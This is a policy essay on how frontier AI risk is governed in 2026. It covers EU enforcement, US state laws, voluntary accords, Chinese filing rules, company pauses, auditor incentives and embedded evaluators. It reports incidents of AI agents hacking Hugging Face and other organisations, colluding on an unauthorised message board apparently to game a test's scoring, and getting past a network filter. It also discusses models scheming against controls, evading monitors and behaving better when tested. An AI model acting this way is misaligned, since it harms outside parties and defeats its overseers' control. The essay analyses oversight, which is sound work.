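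The dangers listed by the Commission include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, offensive hacking, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). A public body has therefore decided which harms matter, but not how much of each is tolerable.

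That question comes up in the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025). Signing the code is voluntary, and developers may show in other ways that they comply with the law, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. A developer that signs has to write a framework that includes:

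- its criteria for deciding whether a systemic risk is acceptable, and a justification for them
- a series of risk tiers, and the safeguards it would need at each one
- an estimate of when it will have a model in a higher tier than any of its existing models
- whether outsiders, including governments, influence its decision to go ahead with a model, and if so how
- who in the company is responsible for assessing and reducing the risks

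Under the fourth item, an AI developer has to describe any process that gives a government influence over a release, but it doesn't need to have such a process. The same requirement would be strange for a nuclear operator, which can't start a reactor until the regulator is satisfied.

Before putting a model on the market, the developer identifies the risks, analyses them and compares them with its own criteria. If the risks are unacceptable, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. In the release example, the developer would be in charge of the 1% limit, the estimate of p and the safeguards.

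Suppose one developer lets a model raise the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack by up to 0.1 percentage points, and another allows 1 point. Both could comply with the code if they justified their figures, though the second would accept ten times as much added risk. The AI Office would have some grounds to object, because the code calls for a state-of-the-art framework and says that following the code is not conclusive evidence of obeying the law. The Commission could gradually make the criteria stricter by rejecting weak justifications. It would then be setting risk policy case by case, starting each time from a figure the developer proposed.

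The AI Office might have little time to review a signatory's framework before a model is released. The signatory has to confirm the framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market, and then has five working days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy. In the tightest case, the AI Office would have that copy for about a week before the release.

### The Commission's powers since August 2026

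The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can act in several steps:

1. It sends the developer a formal request for information.
2. If the answers are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office can evaluate the model. The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the Commission appoint independent experts to do this and request access to the model, including its source code.
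3. The AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding.
4. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, it can request safeguards, or ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15m, whichever is higher, for refusing access or ignoring such a request. A company with a turnover of €50bn would risk a fine of up to €1.5bn. If an early release earned it €2bn, the release would still be profitable even if the Commission were certain to impose the fine. The power to take a model off the market is therefore probably more important for the largest companies.

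Article 93 allows the Commission to request safeguards against a systemic risk once an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it. As in the release example, an independent assessment comes before the request. But the Commission has no public limit to compare the assessment with, so a developer's lawyers could reasonably ask how much risk counts as serious.

Until August the Commission depended on developers' goodwill. In May 2026, The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a model built for cybersecurity. The Commission had also met Anthropic four or five times about Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, but had not yet discussed access. As enforcement began, the AI Office took on 38 more people, according to Associated Press' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes,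 illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), and opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers.

The European Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two groups of requests. One went to developers, including some of the most advanced, and covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright and training content. In September, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported that the Commission was building its own secure test environments so that it would not have to rely only on information from developers.

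The first serious test of these powers concerns two sets of incidents. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude models had attacked three organisations during testing. In October the Commission asked both companies for details, including whether the attacks had affected anyone in the EU. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in early December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. Four months after the Commission's powers began, a spokesperson would confirm only that it had sent requests for information, the first step in enforcement, and was assessing the replies.

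The Commission may also lack authority over what happened. Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disagree about how far the AI Act reaches, and Euronews asked in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) whether it covers models that escape from a test. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. But Article 55 refers to risks from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use, and Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the exemption applies, the Commission will have no authority over models during research and testing, when these cases show they can already attack outsiders.

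### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have yearly revenue above $500m. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk, test models against them and choose safeguards. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state's emergency office about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days.

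SB 53 defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1bn of damage, in one of several listed ways. It sets no maximum probability for such a catastrophe. A developer could in principle write a 5% limit into its framework, release a model with a 3% risk and comply with the law, provided it was open about it. Few companies would dare to publish such a figure, and transparency laws rely heavily on that fear of embarrassment. But a company can avoid the embarrassment by stating its thresholds as capabilities and giving no figure for risk.

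A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish its reasons within 30 days, but it doesn't need permission to make the change. The maximum penalty is $1m per violation, which is less than 0.2% of yearly revenue for any company large enough to have these duties.

Developers can meet many of the European and Californian rules with one document. METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models, sorted what a framework could contain by whether it came from the EU's code, SB 53 or neither.

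New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It resembles California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, and it creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". This would have given state officials and judges a part in deciding how much risk is reasonable, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the law closer to California's.

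### Washington's voluntary accord

The federal testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. It tests models for dangerous abilities such as hacking, mostly under voluntary agreements with developers, and it can't block a release. It doesn't need an agreement to test models that anyone can download, such as those from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and it published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in 2025.

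In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to set up a voluntary scheme for examining frontier models before release. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) attributes the order to concern about the models' hacking abilities. Then on 29 September he and the leaders of six technology companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised four layers of control:

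- internal controls that monitor models for dangers such as hacking and help with biological or chemical weapons
- an internal team that checks the controls and fixes problems
- an external auditor
- an independent committee of the board

This is close to the internal separation that Campos and colleagues recommended for companies, with an outside check added. It could considerably improve how developers manage risk. But none of the four layers is a public limit on risk, and the accord gives no official the power to stop a release. Trump described the promises as "morally binding".

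Officials met the signatories again on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year. They are to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim to" have the board committees meet by then. An auditor hired in December may therefore start work before the company has set these standards.

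In October, Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate federal policy. Its report is due after 120 days, around the start of February. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* says the force's reported charter includes considering whether developers should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get round safeguards. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that Congress had not authorised the initiative. A president can change or abandon a task force like this one far more easily than a law.

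Clayton has been firm that managing the risk is the developers' job. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) quotes him telling developers whose products hack websites that "you are responsible". He said this after Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests. For oversight, he has pointed to how financial regulators such as the Federal Reserve supervise risk management. But bank supervisors have legal powers that his task force lacks, and the German banks studied by Behn and colleagues still underreported their risks.

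### Testing in Britain and filing in China

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023, tests frontier models and studies their safeguards. It has no licensing powers and can't compel companies to give it access. In May 2026, The Decoder reported that only the institute had been able to test Claude Mythos directly. The European Commission had no access to the model at the time, even though it had a law on AI. Developers may cooperate more readily with a body that has technical staff and can't punish them. But they can stop cooperating at any time, and if the institute finds a serious danger, the government has to persuade the developer to act on it.

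China's system is the closest to licensing. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The company tests the service and submits the results, and officials can run their own tests before they accept the filing. In practice, the company can't legally launch the service until it completes the filing.

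A national technical standard sets numerical thresholds for some of these requirements. In a sample of at least 1,000 test questions, at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The service must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The 5% limit stops a company from passing by making its chatbot refuse nearly everything.

The Chinese state has set a limit before seeing any company's results, which neither the EU nor the US has done. But the standard mainly covers political content, discrimination, privacy and similar harms. A 90% pass rate may be sensible for offensive answers, because officials can count them and each one does limited damage, but it would make no sense for instructions that help somebody build a biological weapon. The filing rules also don't apply to models that a company uses only internally, so an incident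 like the American testing ones could happen in China before any filing was due.

### Decisions inside the companies

Developers hold most of these roles, so it matters who decides within each company. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared five company frameworks with international risk management standards. At Anthropic, a "Responsible Scaling Officer" and the chief executive made the final decision on whether some safeguards were sufficient, and shared plans with the board and a separate trust. OpenAI had an internal safety advisory group and a board committee that provided oversight. Microsoft gave the responsibility to executive officers, and Google had a safety council.

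The frameworks often omitted basic elements of the standards. Companies frequently did not define risk, explain why they had chosen a particular threshold, or say how a test result translated into a likelihood and severity of harm. Most frameworks did not clearly commit the company to giving risk management enough staff and money. Companies kept discretion over how much to disclose, and some reserved the right to withhold details for security or commercial reasons.

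Companies also decide what to do when the evidence is unclear. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The safeguards were a sensible precaution, but deciding that they were enough despite this doubt was a risk policy choice, which food safety rules would give to public officials.

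### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, promising to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up with the models' abilities. In February 2026, the company replaced the policy with a new version built around published safety plans and risk reports. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor (*Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026).

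Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped alone, the world could become less safe, because developers with weaker protections would continue and set the pace of development. This may well be right, since a careful company that leaves the market will lose its customers to a less careful competitor and have less money for safety research and less influence over what others do.

But every developer can make the same argument about the others. Anthropic also had to judge for itself whether it was far enough ahead to pause, and a company that wants to continue has a reason to see its rivals as close. In the terms of the release example, the company loosened its limit because a rival might not respect one, not because it had found that p was lower. A government with the same worry could also apply the limit to the rival, at least within its own territory.

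Anthropic made the change in public, and outsiders may learn more from the risk reports than they did from the old pledge. But nobody outside the company had to approve the change. Norwegian oil companies also write their own limits, but a regulator has legal powers over their activity.

### OpenAI and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels, High and Critical. Under the April 2025 version, if a model reached the Critical level, OpenAI had to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. That version also let OpenAI adjust its requirements, under certain conditions, if another developer released a dangerous system without comparable protection. This provision has much the same rationale as Anthropic's change.

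On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level for cyber risk. Reuters reported that OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls (*OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, 2026). On 1 September, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model at the Critical level, and it began releasing the model two days later.

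The public version of OpenAI's Astra refuses advanced hacking requests. Axios reported, in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), that only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities. A developer can release a model with a Critical capability without contradicting itself if the safeguards prevent most of the harm. Network defenders also benefit from tools that find weaknesses before attackers do.

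In 27 days, OpenAI went from being unsure of the model's abilities to releasing it. It made each of the main decisions itself, judging how dangerous the model was, choosing the safeguards and deciding that the remaining risk was acceptable. The Critical threshold is defined by a model's capabilities, so outsiders could not use it to check whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

Later that month, the same arrangement led to the opposite result. Citing the Wall Street Journal, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do in internal tests. Good risk management should sometimes lead a developer to give up a launch because of its own risk assessment.

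### When developers chose to stop

There were other pauses in 2026:

- **OpenAI, August.** After the attack on Hugging Face, it stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on hold until 28 August.
- **Anthropic, August.** In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it said it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.
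- **OpenAI, September.** An agent in a training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run. It then announced a much wider pause in training and testing its most capable models with tools, and said it would resume training when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.
- **Meta.** Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September that it had delayed a model called Muse over safety and security concerns.

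These decisions count against the view that companies will never stop unless forced. They are also consistent with Abrahamsen and Aven's offshore argument, because by August 2026 pausing may well have been in the companies' own interest. OpenAI and Anthropic had just admitted to attacks on other organisations, and faced possible lawsuits, lost customers and new laws. Managers could have chosen to pause out of either public spirit or self-interest, so we can infer little from the pauses about what a developer would do if only its own staff knew of a danger.

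Most of the pauses also came after incidents. Each company decided how long to stop, what to fix and when the fix was good enough, and its competitors could carry on. Outsiders know only about the pauses that companies announce, so they can't count how often staff proposed a pause and executives refused.

Some developers say they should not make these decisions alone. OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September. Three days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which proposed that developers accept outside evaluators inside their companies, coordinate the pace of development across the industry and seek cooperation between countries. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry should control its pace. The call for coordination is consistent with Anthropic's reason for dropping its pledge, since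 a joint slowdown would not let a less careful rival take the lead. Calling for collective limits is also convenient for a company that continues to release models without them, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

Zuckerberg disagreed, implying that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and citing Meta's own delay. His position has some merit, because a company can hold back a faulty model without stopping other companies whose models are sound. But this approach depends on every developer making the right choice nearly every time. Suppose each of the accord's six signatories had one dangerous model and a 90% chance of holding it back. If they decided independently, the chance that all six models stayed unreleased would be 0.9⁶, or about 53%.

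## Who should assess frontier AI independently, and what must they see?

An outside assessor could catch a dangerous model that its developer had wrongly cleared for release. But the assessor needs the skill to find flaws in the developer's reasoning, access to the evidence behind it, and an income that doesn't depend on the developer liking the findings.

### The safety case as a division of labour

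In a safety case, the developer supplies the claims, the evidence and the argument that connects them. The assessor looks for false claims, weak evidence and dangers that the developer left out, but doesn't have to write a case of its own. The developer, which knows the system best, bears the burden of proof, and an assessor with nothing to gain from a launch judges whether the developer has met it.

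Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes assessments of this kind, in which outsiders try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims. Apollo tests whether AI models *scheme*, meaning that they covertly work against their developers. In November 2026 it agreed to examine four claims about OpenAI's models, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. In plain terms they are:

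- Training did not give the models a reason to subvert OpenAI's controls.
- Demanding tests do not bring out subversion.
- The models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI's own staff were using them.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

The third claim depends on how reliably OpenAI can detect attempts to get round the controls. Suppose a model made three attempts. If monitoring catches 90% of attempts, the chance that it misses all three is 0.1%. If it catches 20%, the chance is 51%. Logs that record no attempts are therefore weak evidence until somebody has tested the monitoring, and the developer has little reason to test it rigorously once it has such logs.

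A bad safety case can also get everyone's approval. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave (2009) found that the people preparing its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for so long. They left many hazards unresolved, and an outside adviser approved the work anyway. An assessor has to be willing to reject a safety case, as well as being formally independent.

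Some workshop participants wanted a similar division, with outsiders challenging and extending developers' own risk models. Jackson and colleagues think this matters most when a regulator uses a risk model to set a threshold, because people must then see the process as independent and open to challenge. One caveat from the workshop was that an organisation should not audit a developer it has previously provided services to.

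### State assessors or private auditors?

Three kinds of body could do the challenging:

| | State body | Private auditor | Licensed private regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the detailed requirements | The state | The state, a standards body or the developer | The private regulator, to meet the state's goals |
| Who chooses the assessor | The state | Usually the developer | The developer, from a licensed list |
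| Who pays | Taxpayers, or the industry through fees | Usually the developer | The developer |
| Main weakness | Hiring enough experts | Fear of losing a client | The state has to measure results |

To work out when the state should do the job itself, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries, mainly in the United States. They divided an audit into three steps: developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it. Public bodies took a larger part when:

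- an accident could badly hurt outsiders
- the risks were uncertain
- checking a company's claims was expensive
- the audit involved sensitive information

They call this combination *criticality*. It is high in civil aviation, where the aviation authority takes part in all three steps. For devices that emit radio waves, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the state judges only the auditors. Where criticality is low, the choice of auditor depends on efficiency, meaning which body already has the staff, skill and access to do the audit well.

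For AI, these criteria suggest a mix of public and private assessors. Stein and colleagues want public bodies directly involved in the most safety-critical tests, especially *white-box* tests, which examine a model's internals, and *grey-box* tests, which use partial access to them. Private firms under public oversight could audit a company's management and security and run *black-box* tests, in which the tester sees only the model's answers.

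The comparison describes how countries divide the work but doesn't assess how well the division performs. Stein and colleagues acknowledge this, and assume that a regime works when the auditor suits the conditions. Aviation is an awkward example for them because it shows that a public body can hold a role in law while somebody else performs most of it. The FAA took part in every step, but it left most of the certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing's own staff.

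Khan (2026) notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that governments usually turn to private assessors when officials have too many cases to handle. Because there are only about five frontier developers, she thinks government assessors could be faster to set up and easier to keep independent, although the number of assessments could grow as developers release more versions and use more models internally.

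As a hypothetical example, if five developers each released six models a year, and each assessment took ten people two months, a state body would need 50 assessors. Assessing a new version from each developer every week with the same care would take more than 400. Stein and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that a large jurisdiction such as the EU or the US could need hundreds of staff. A sensible rule would therefore reserve full assessments for important changes.

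Paying expert assessors is difficult. Khan says a draft bill in the US House implies about $100m a year for CAISI, the federal testing centre. At $500,000 per expert, that would pay for 200 people and leave nothing for secure computers. Many of the best candidates have worked for the developers and may want to go back, so she calls for rules that keep officials off cases involving a former employer and make them wait before returning to industry.

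Private auditors can pay more, but they have an incentive to please their clients. An auditor with three clients who each pay $4m a year would lose a third of its income if a harsh report drove one away. Khan adds that hardly any firms are qualified to audit frontier AI. OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for a federal law, which would build on state measures including Illinois's SB 315, would nonetheless require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The audit would, as Khan points out, test whether a company had complied with its own framework, so a developer with a weak framework could pass.

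California's AB 1405, a bill introduced in 2025, proposed a public register of AI auditors, a way to report their misconduct and rules on conflicts of interest. A register would help a regulator notice if one firm had approved several models that later failed, though it wouldn't change who pays the firm.

### Licensed private regulators

Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose a more ambitious private role:

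1. The government sets the results it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
2. Private regulators apply for a licence by showing that their methods achieve those results.
3. Every company in the industry must buy the services of a licensed regulator, and can switch between them.
4. The private regulator writes requirements, monitors the company and penalises violations.
5. The government checks the results, and suspends or revokes the licences of regulators that fall short.

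In Hadfield and Clark's proposal, the government sets risk policy and private regulators compete on cost and convenience. Competition gives these regulators a reason to invent better ways of checking companies, such as software that looks for dangerous patterns in data from every car on the road. Hadfield and Clark doubt that public agencies would ever build such tools. A private regulator could also work in several countries, with each government setting its own goals, which would suit products sold worldwide.

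For frontier AI, the proposal has two difficulties. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that two or three companies would be too few customers to support a competitive market of regulators, and five might not be much better. The government also has to tell whether a private regulator is achieving its goals. It can count car accidents, but a bad AI regulator could go years without a catastrophe. The government would have to judge the regulator's methods instead, which takes much of the expertise that the proposal was meant to save it from needing.

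Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that credit rating agencies approved investments that collapsed in 2008. They attribute that failure, like the FAA's, to governments that did not oversee the bodies they relied on. Hadfield advised OpenAI and Clark co-founded Anthropic, so both have ties to companies that would be customers of the regulators.

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a voluntary version of the idea. A government commission would license several private bodies. A developer that met one body's standards and passed an annual audit could not be sued for harm its customers caused by misusing its models. It would lose that protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

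Ball argues that the alternatives are worse. Under ordinary liability law, judges and juries with no special knowledge would write the first real safety standards, one unusual case at a time. A single government regulator would probably adapt too slowly. Several private bodies could try different methods and might understand developers better than officials do.

Ball's plan also has a defence against lax regulators. If the commission revokes a private body's licence, every developer that body certified loses its protection from lawsuits, including those that did nothing wrong. Ball admits that this is a blunt instrument, but it gives developers a reason to avoid a body with a reputation for leniency. However, if one body certified four of the five largest developers and failed to notice serious faults at one of them, the commission might hesitate to revoke its licence, because that would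 expose the other three to lawsuits as well.

The larger drawback is that someone harmed by a criminal using a certified model could usually sue only the criminal, who may be untraceable or poor. Ball suggests possible limits, such as ending the developer's protection when the damage exceeds $500m. The original version of California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, proposed a similar bargain. Private bodies designated by the state's attorney general would have certified developers, which could then have used the certificate as a defence in some lawsuits.

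### Paying auditors differently: the Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from factories in India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment in Gujarat, where the law required certain factories to have a private auditor measure their pollution and submit the results to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

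The experiment covered 473 factories. About half kept the usual system, and the rest got a new one:

- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent technical staff repeated a random sample of the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the usual system, a suspicious number of readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, while 59% exceeded it in the repeat measurements. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied.

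In response, the factories cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, about a fifth of the typical spread between factories, and the worst polluters cut the most. This result matters more than the better reports, because better reports alone don't reduce pollution. The reduction probably depended on a regulator that was ready to punish extreme violations once it could see them.

The researchers changed several things together, so nobody can say how much each contributed. Paying from a pool might have achieved little without repeat measurements. The results may also be harder to reproduce for AI. Technical staff can measure a chimney again with the same instrument, but two competent assessors may disagree about whether a model's odd behaviour is a sign of scheming. It is also impossible to pay assessors for accuracy when nobody knows the right answer.

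Still, much of the design would carry over to frontier AI. A regulator could charge every frontier developer a fee, choose the assessors and pay them from the pooled fees. It could pick assessors at random from those with the right skills, since an expert on pathogens may know little about hacking. Public staff could repeat a sample of the tests on the same version of the model. Jackson and colleagues list random assignment among the arrangements that researchers should study for AI.

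### What access each finding needs

How much an assessor must see depends on the question:

| Question | Access needed |
|---|---|
| Can an ordinary user get dangerous help? | The product, as customers use it |
| What could somebody do if the safeguards failed? | A version without safeguards |
| Did training encourage bad behaviour? | Training data and records, and earlier versions of the model |
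| Do staff follow the safety procedures? | Incident reports, internal messages and private interviews |
| Does the model misbehave inside the company? | Systems that only staff use, and the logs from monitoring them |

Testing only the finished product can mislead an assessor. Suppose a filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests, and the model behind it would answer all of them. An assessor who sends 50 such requests has a 61% chance of seeing every one blocked. An attacker who sends 5,000 would expect about 50 answers, and a thief who stole the model could remove the filter. An assessor given a version without the filter could discover the underlying ability in a few minutes.

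Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives further reasons why a test just before release comes too late. Some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally, which may be long before the model is sold. Risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. A model may also behave better than usual if it recognises that it is being tested.

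METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows what inside evidence can add. METR documented the incident with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. In August 2026, METR reported that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other during a test of their hacking abilities, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the test was scored, not to steal the answers.

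Hugging Face could see that somebody had attacked it, but it could not read the agents' messages to each other. Apollo thinks a test of the final version could not have caught the problem either, because it arose much earlier in development.

The investigation also had limits. METR called it "brief", and it began after the attack, so it could explain the harm but not prevent it. The finding about motive is an inference from what the agents did and wrote, which may not reveal everything that drove them. Transcripts alone can't show whether training had rewarded similar behaviour. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that METR's proposed method for investigating incidents includes studying the training conditions and interviewing staff.

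METR also needed OpenAI's cooperation, whereas a lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents. California sued OpenAI in November, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the attorney general alleges the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". But lawsuits are slow and usually start after something has gone wrong.

### Embedded evaluators

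An *embedded evaluator* works inside the developer for weeks or months, instead of testing a model from outside. When Dario Amodei proposed this in September 2026, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same and give evaluators "employee-like access". Other industries have long had something similar:

| | US resident nuclear inspectors | US on-site bank examiners | Embedded AI evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
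| Employer | The nuclear regulator | A bank regulator | A non-profit or a company |
| Who chooses them | The regulator | The regulator | The AI developer |
| Basis of their access | Law | Law | Contract |
| Publication | The regulator publishes most inspection reports | Findings mostly stay confidential | The evaluator reports, subject to redactions |

American nuclear plants must give resident inspectors the same immediate access as regular employees, and may not warn staff that an inspector is coming. A dangerous industry therefore already provides the access that Altman's phrase describes. The nuclear industry pays for most of its regulator's work, as banks pay for much of theirs, but a plant that dislikes its inspectors can't stop paying or pick new ones. So industry money need not compromise an assessor, provided the company can't withhold it.

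Anthropic moved first, naming Faculty, a specialist AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator in September. According to Tom's Guide, Anthropic pays for that work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer they assess. Accenture may do honest work, but if it offends Anthropic, it risks losing their joint business as well as the evaluation fee.

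Anthropic announced in October that a team from METR had begun to get employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks. It wants evaluators to own no shares in the company they assess, and it was discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own funding.

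OpenAI signed up four organisations in November, as OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* explains:

- **Apollo Research** is examining the four claims about subversion. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months.
- **METR** is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed. It also plans to test the monitoring.
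- **Transluce**, a research organisation, is reviewing OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* puts the length of the pilot at six weeks.
- **Goodfire**, a company that studies the inner workings of models, is helping OpenAI to monitor and debug training.

Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, so its work is closer to risk management than to independent assessment. Mowshowitz compares it to contract work. Goodfire's work could make the models safer, but under the workshop's rule against mixing service with auditing, Goodfire should not later assess the training it helped to debug.

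Assessors have less access than Altman promised. They can see unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems when their task requires it. But Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, saying that none of them can read OpenAI's internal messages and only two seem free to talk to employees. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance.

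OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships. OpenAI does need to protect secrets, but approval in advance defeats much of the purpose of an interview, which is to hear about problems that management doesn't know about or would rather not discuss. If ten employees each have a 10% chance of speaking up, the chance that at least one does is 65%. If an assessor can talk freely to only two of them, the chance falls to 19%.

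Team size is another worry. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says of METR's team at Anthropic, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He points out that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. Six people can't read everything, but they may not need to. If 20 of a company's records reveal a serious fault, a team that reads a random 10% of all records has about an 88% chance of finding at least one of those 20. This works only if the team, not the company, chooses which records to read.

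Mowshowitz is pleased that OpenAI voluntarily chose credible partners, but thinks the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. Both points seem fair. The pilots give outsiders far more to work with than pre-release testing did, but no law requires OpenAI to renew them.

### Who may publish the findings?

The public gains little from an assessor's independence if the assessor can't tell anyone outside the company about a danger it finds. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators publish, citing two people familiar with the talks. In September, Amodei had said that evaluators should publish their main findings "without editorial control".

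Anthropic disputed that this described all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information but does not seek approval over the full text.

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI is a detailed example of such a compromise. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learned from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

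It is useful for assessors to be able to report a refusal, because readers can draw their own conclusions from it, as buyers do when a seller won't disclose a product's quality. But readers can't tell whether OpenAI withheld a trade secret or an embarrassing fact. Details of how a company trained a model may also be both commercially valuable and essential to judging its risk.

The workshop participants favoured tiered disclosure, in which the public gets the main conclusions and trusted technical bodies get the details. Khan similarly wants developers to file unredacted versions of their transparency reports with a regulator, and wants someone other than the developer to settle disputes over redactions. The same rule would work for assessors' reports. An official could then check whether a redaction protects a legitimate secret or conceals a risk, without publishing anything useful to a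 competitor or a terrorist.

### Keeping assessors independent

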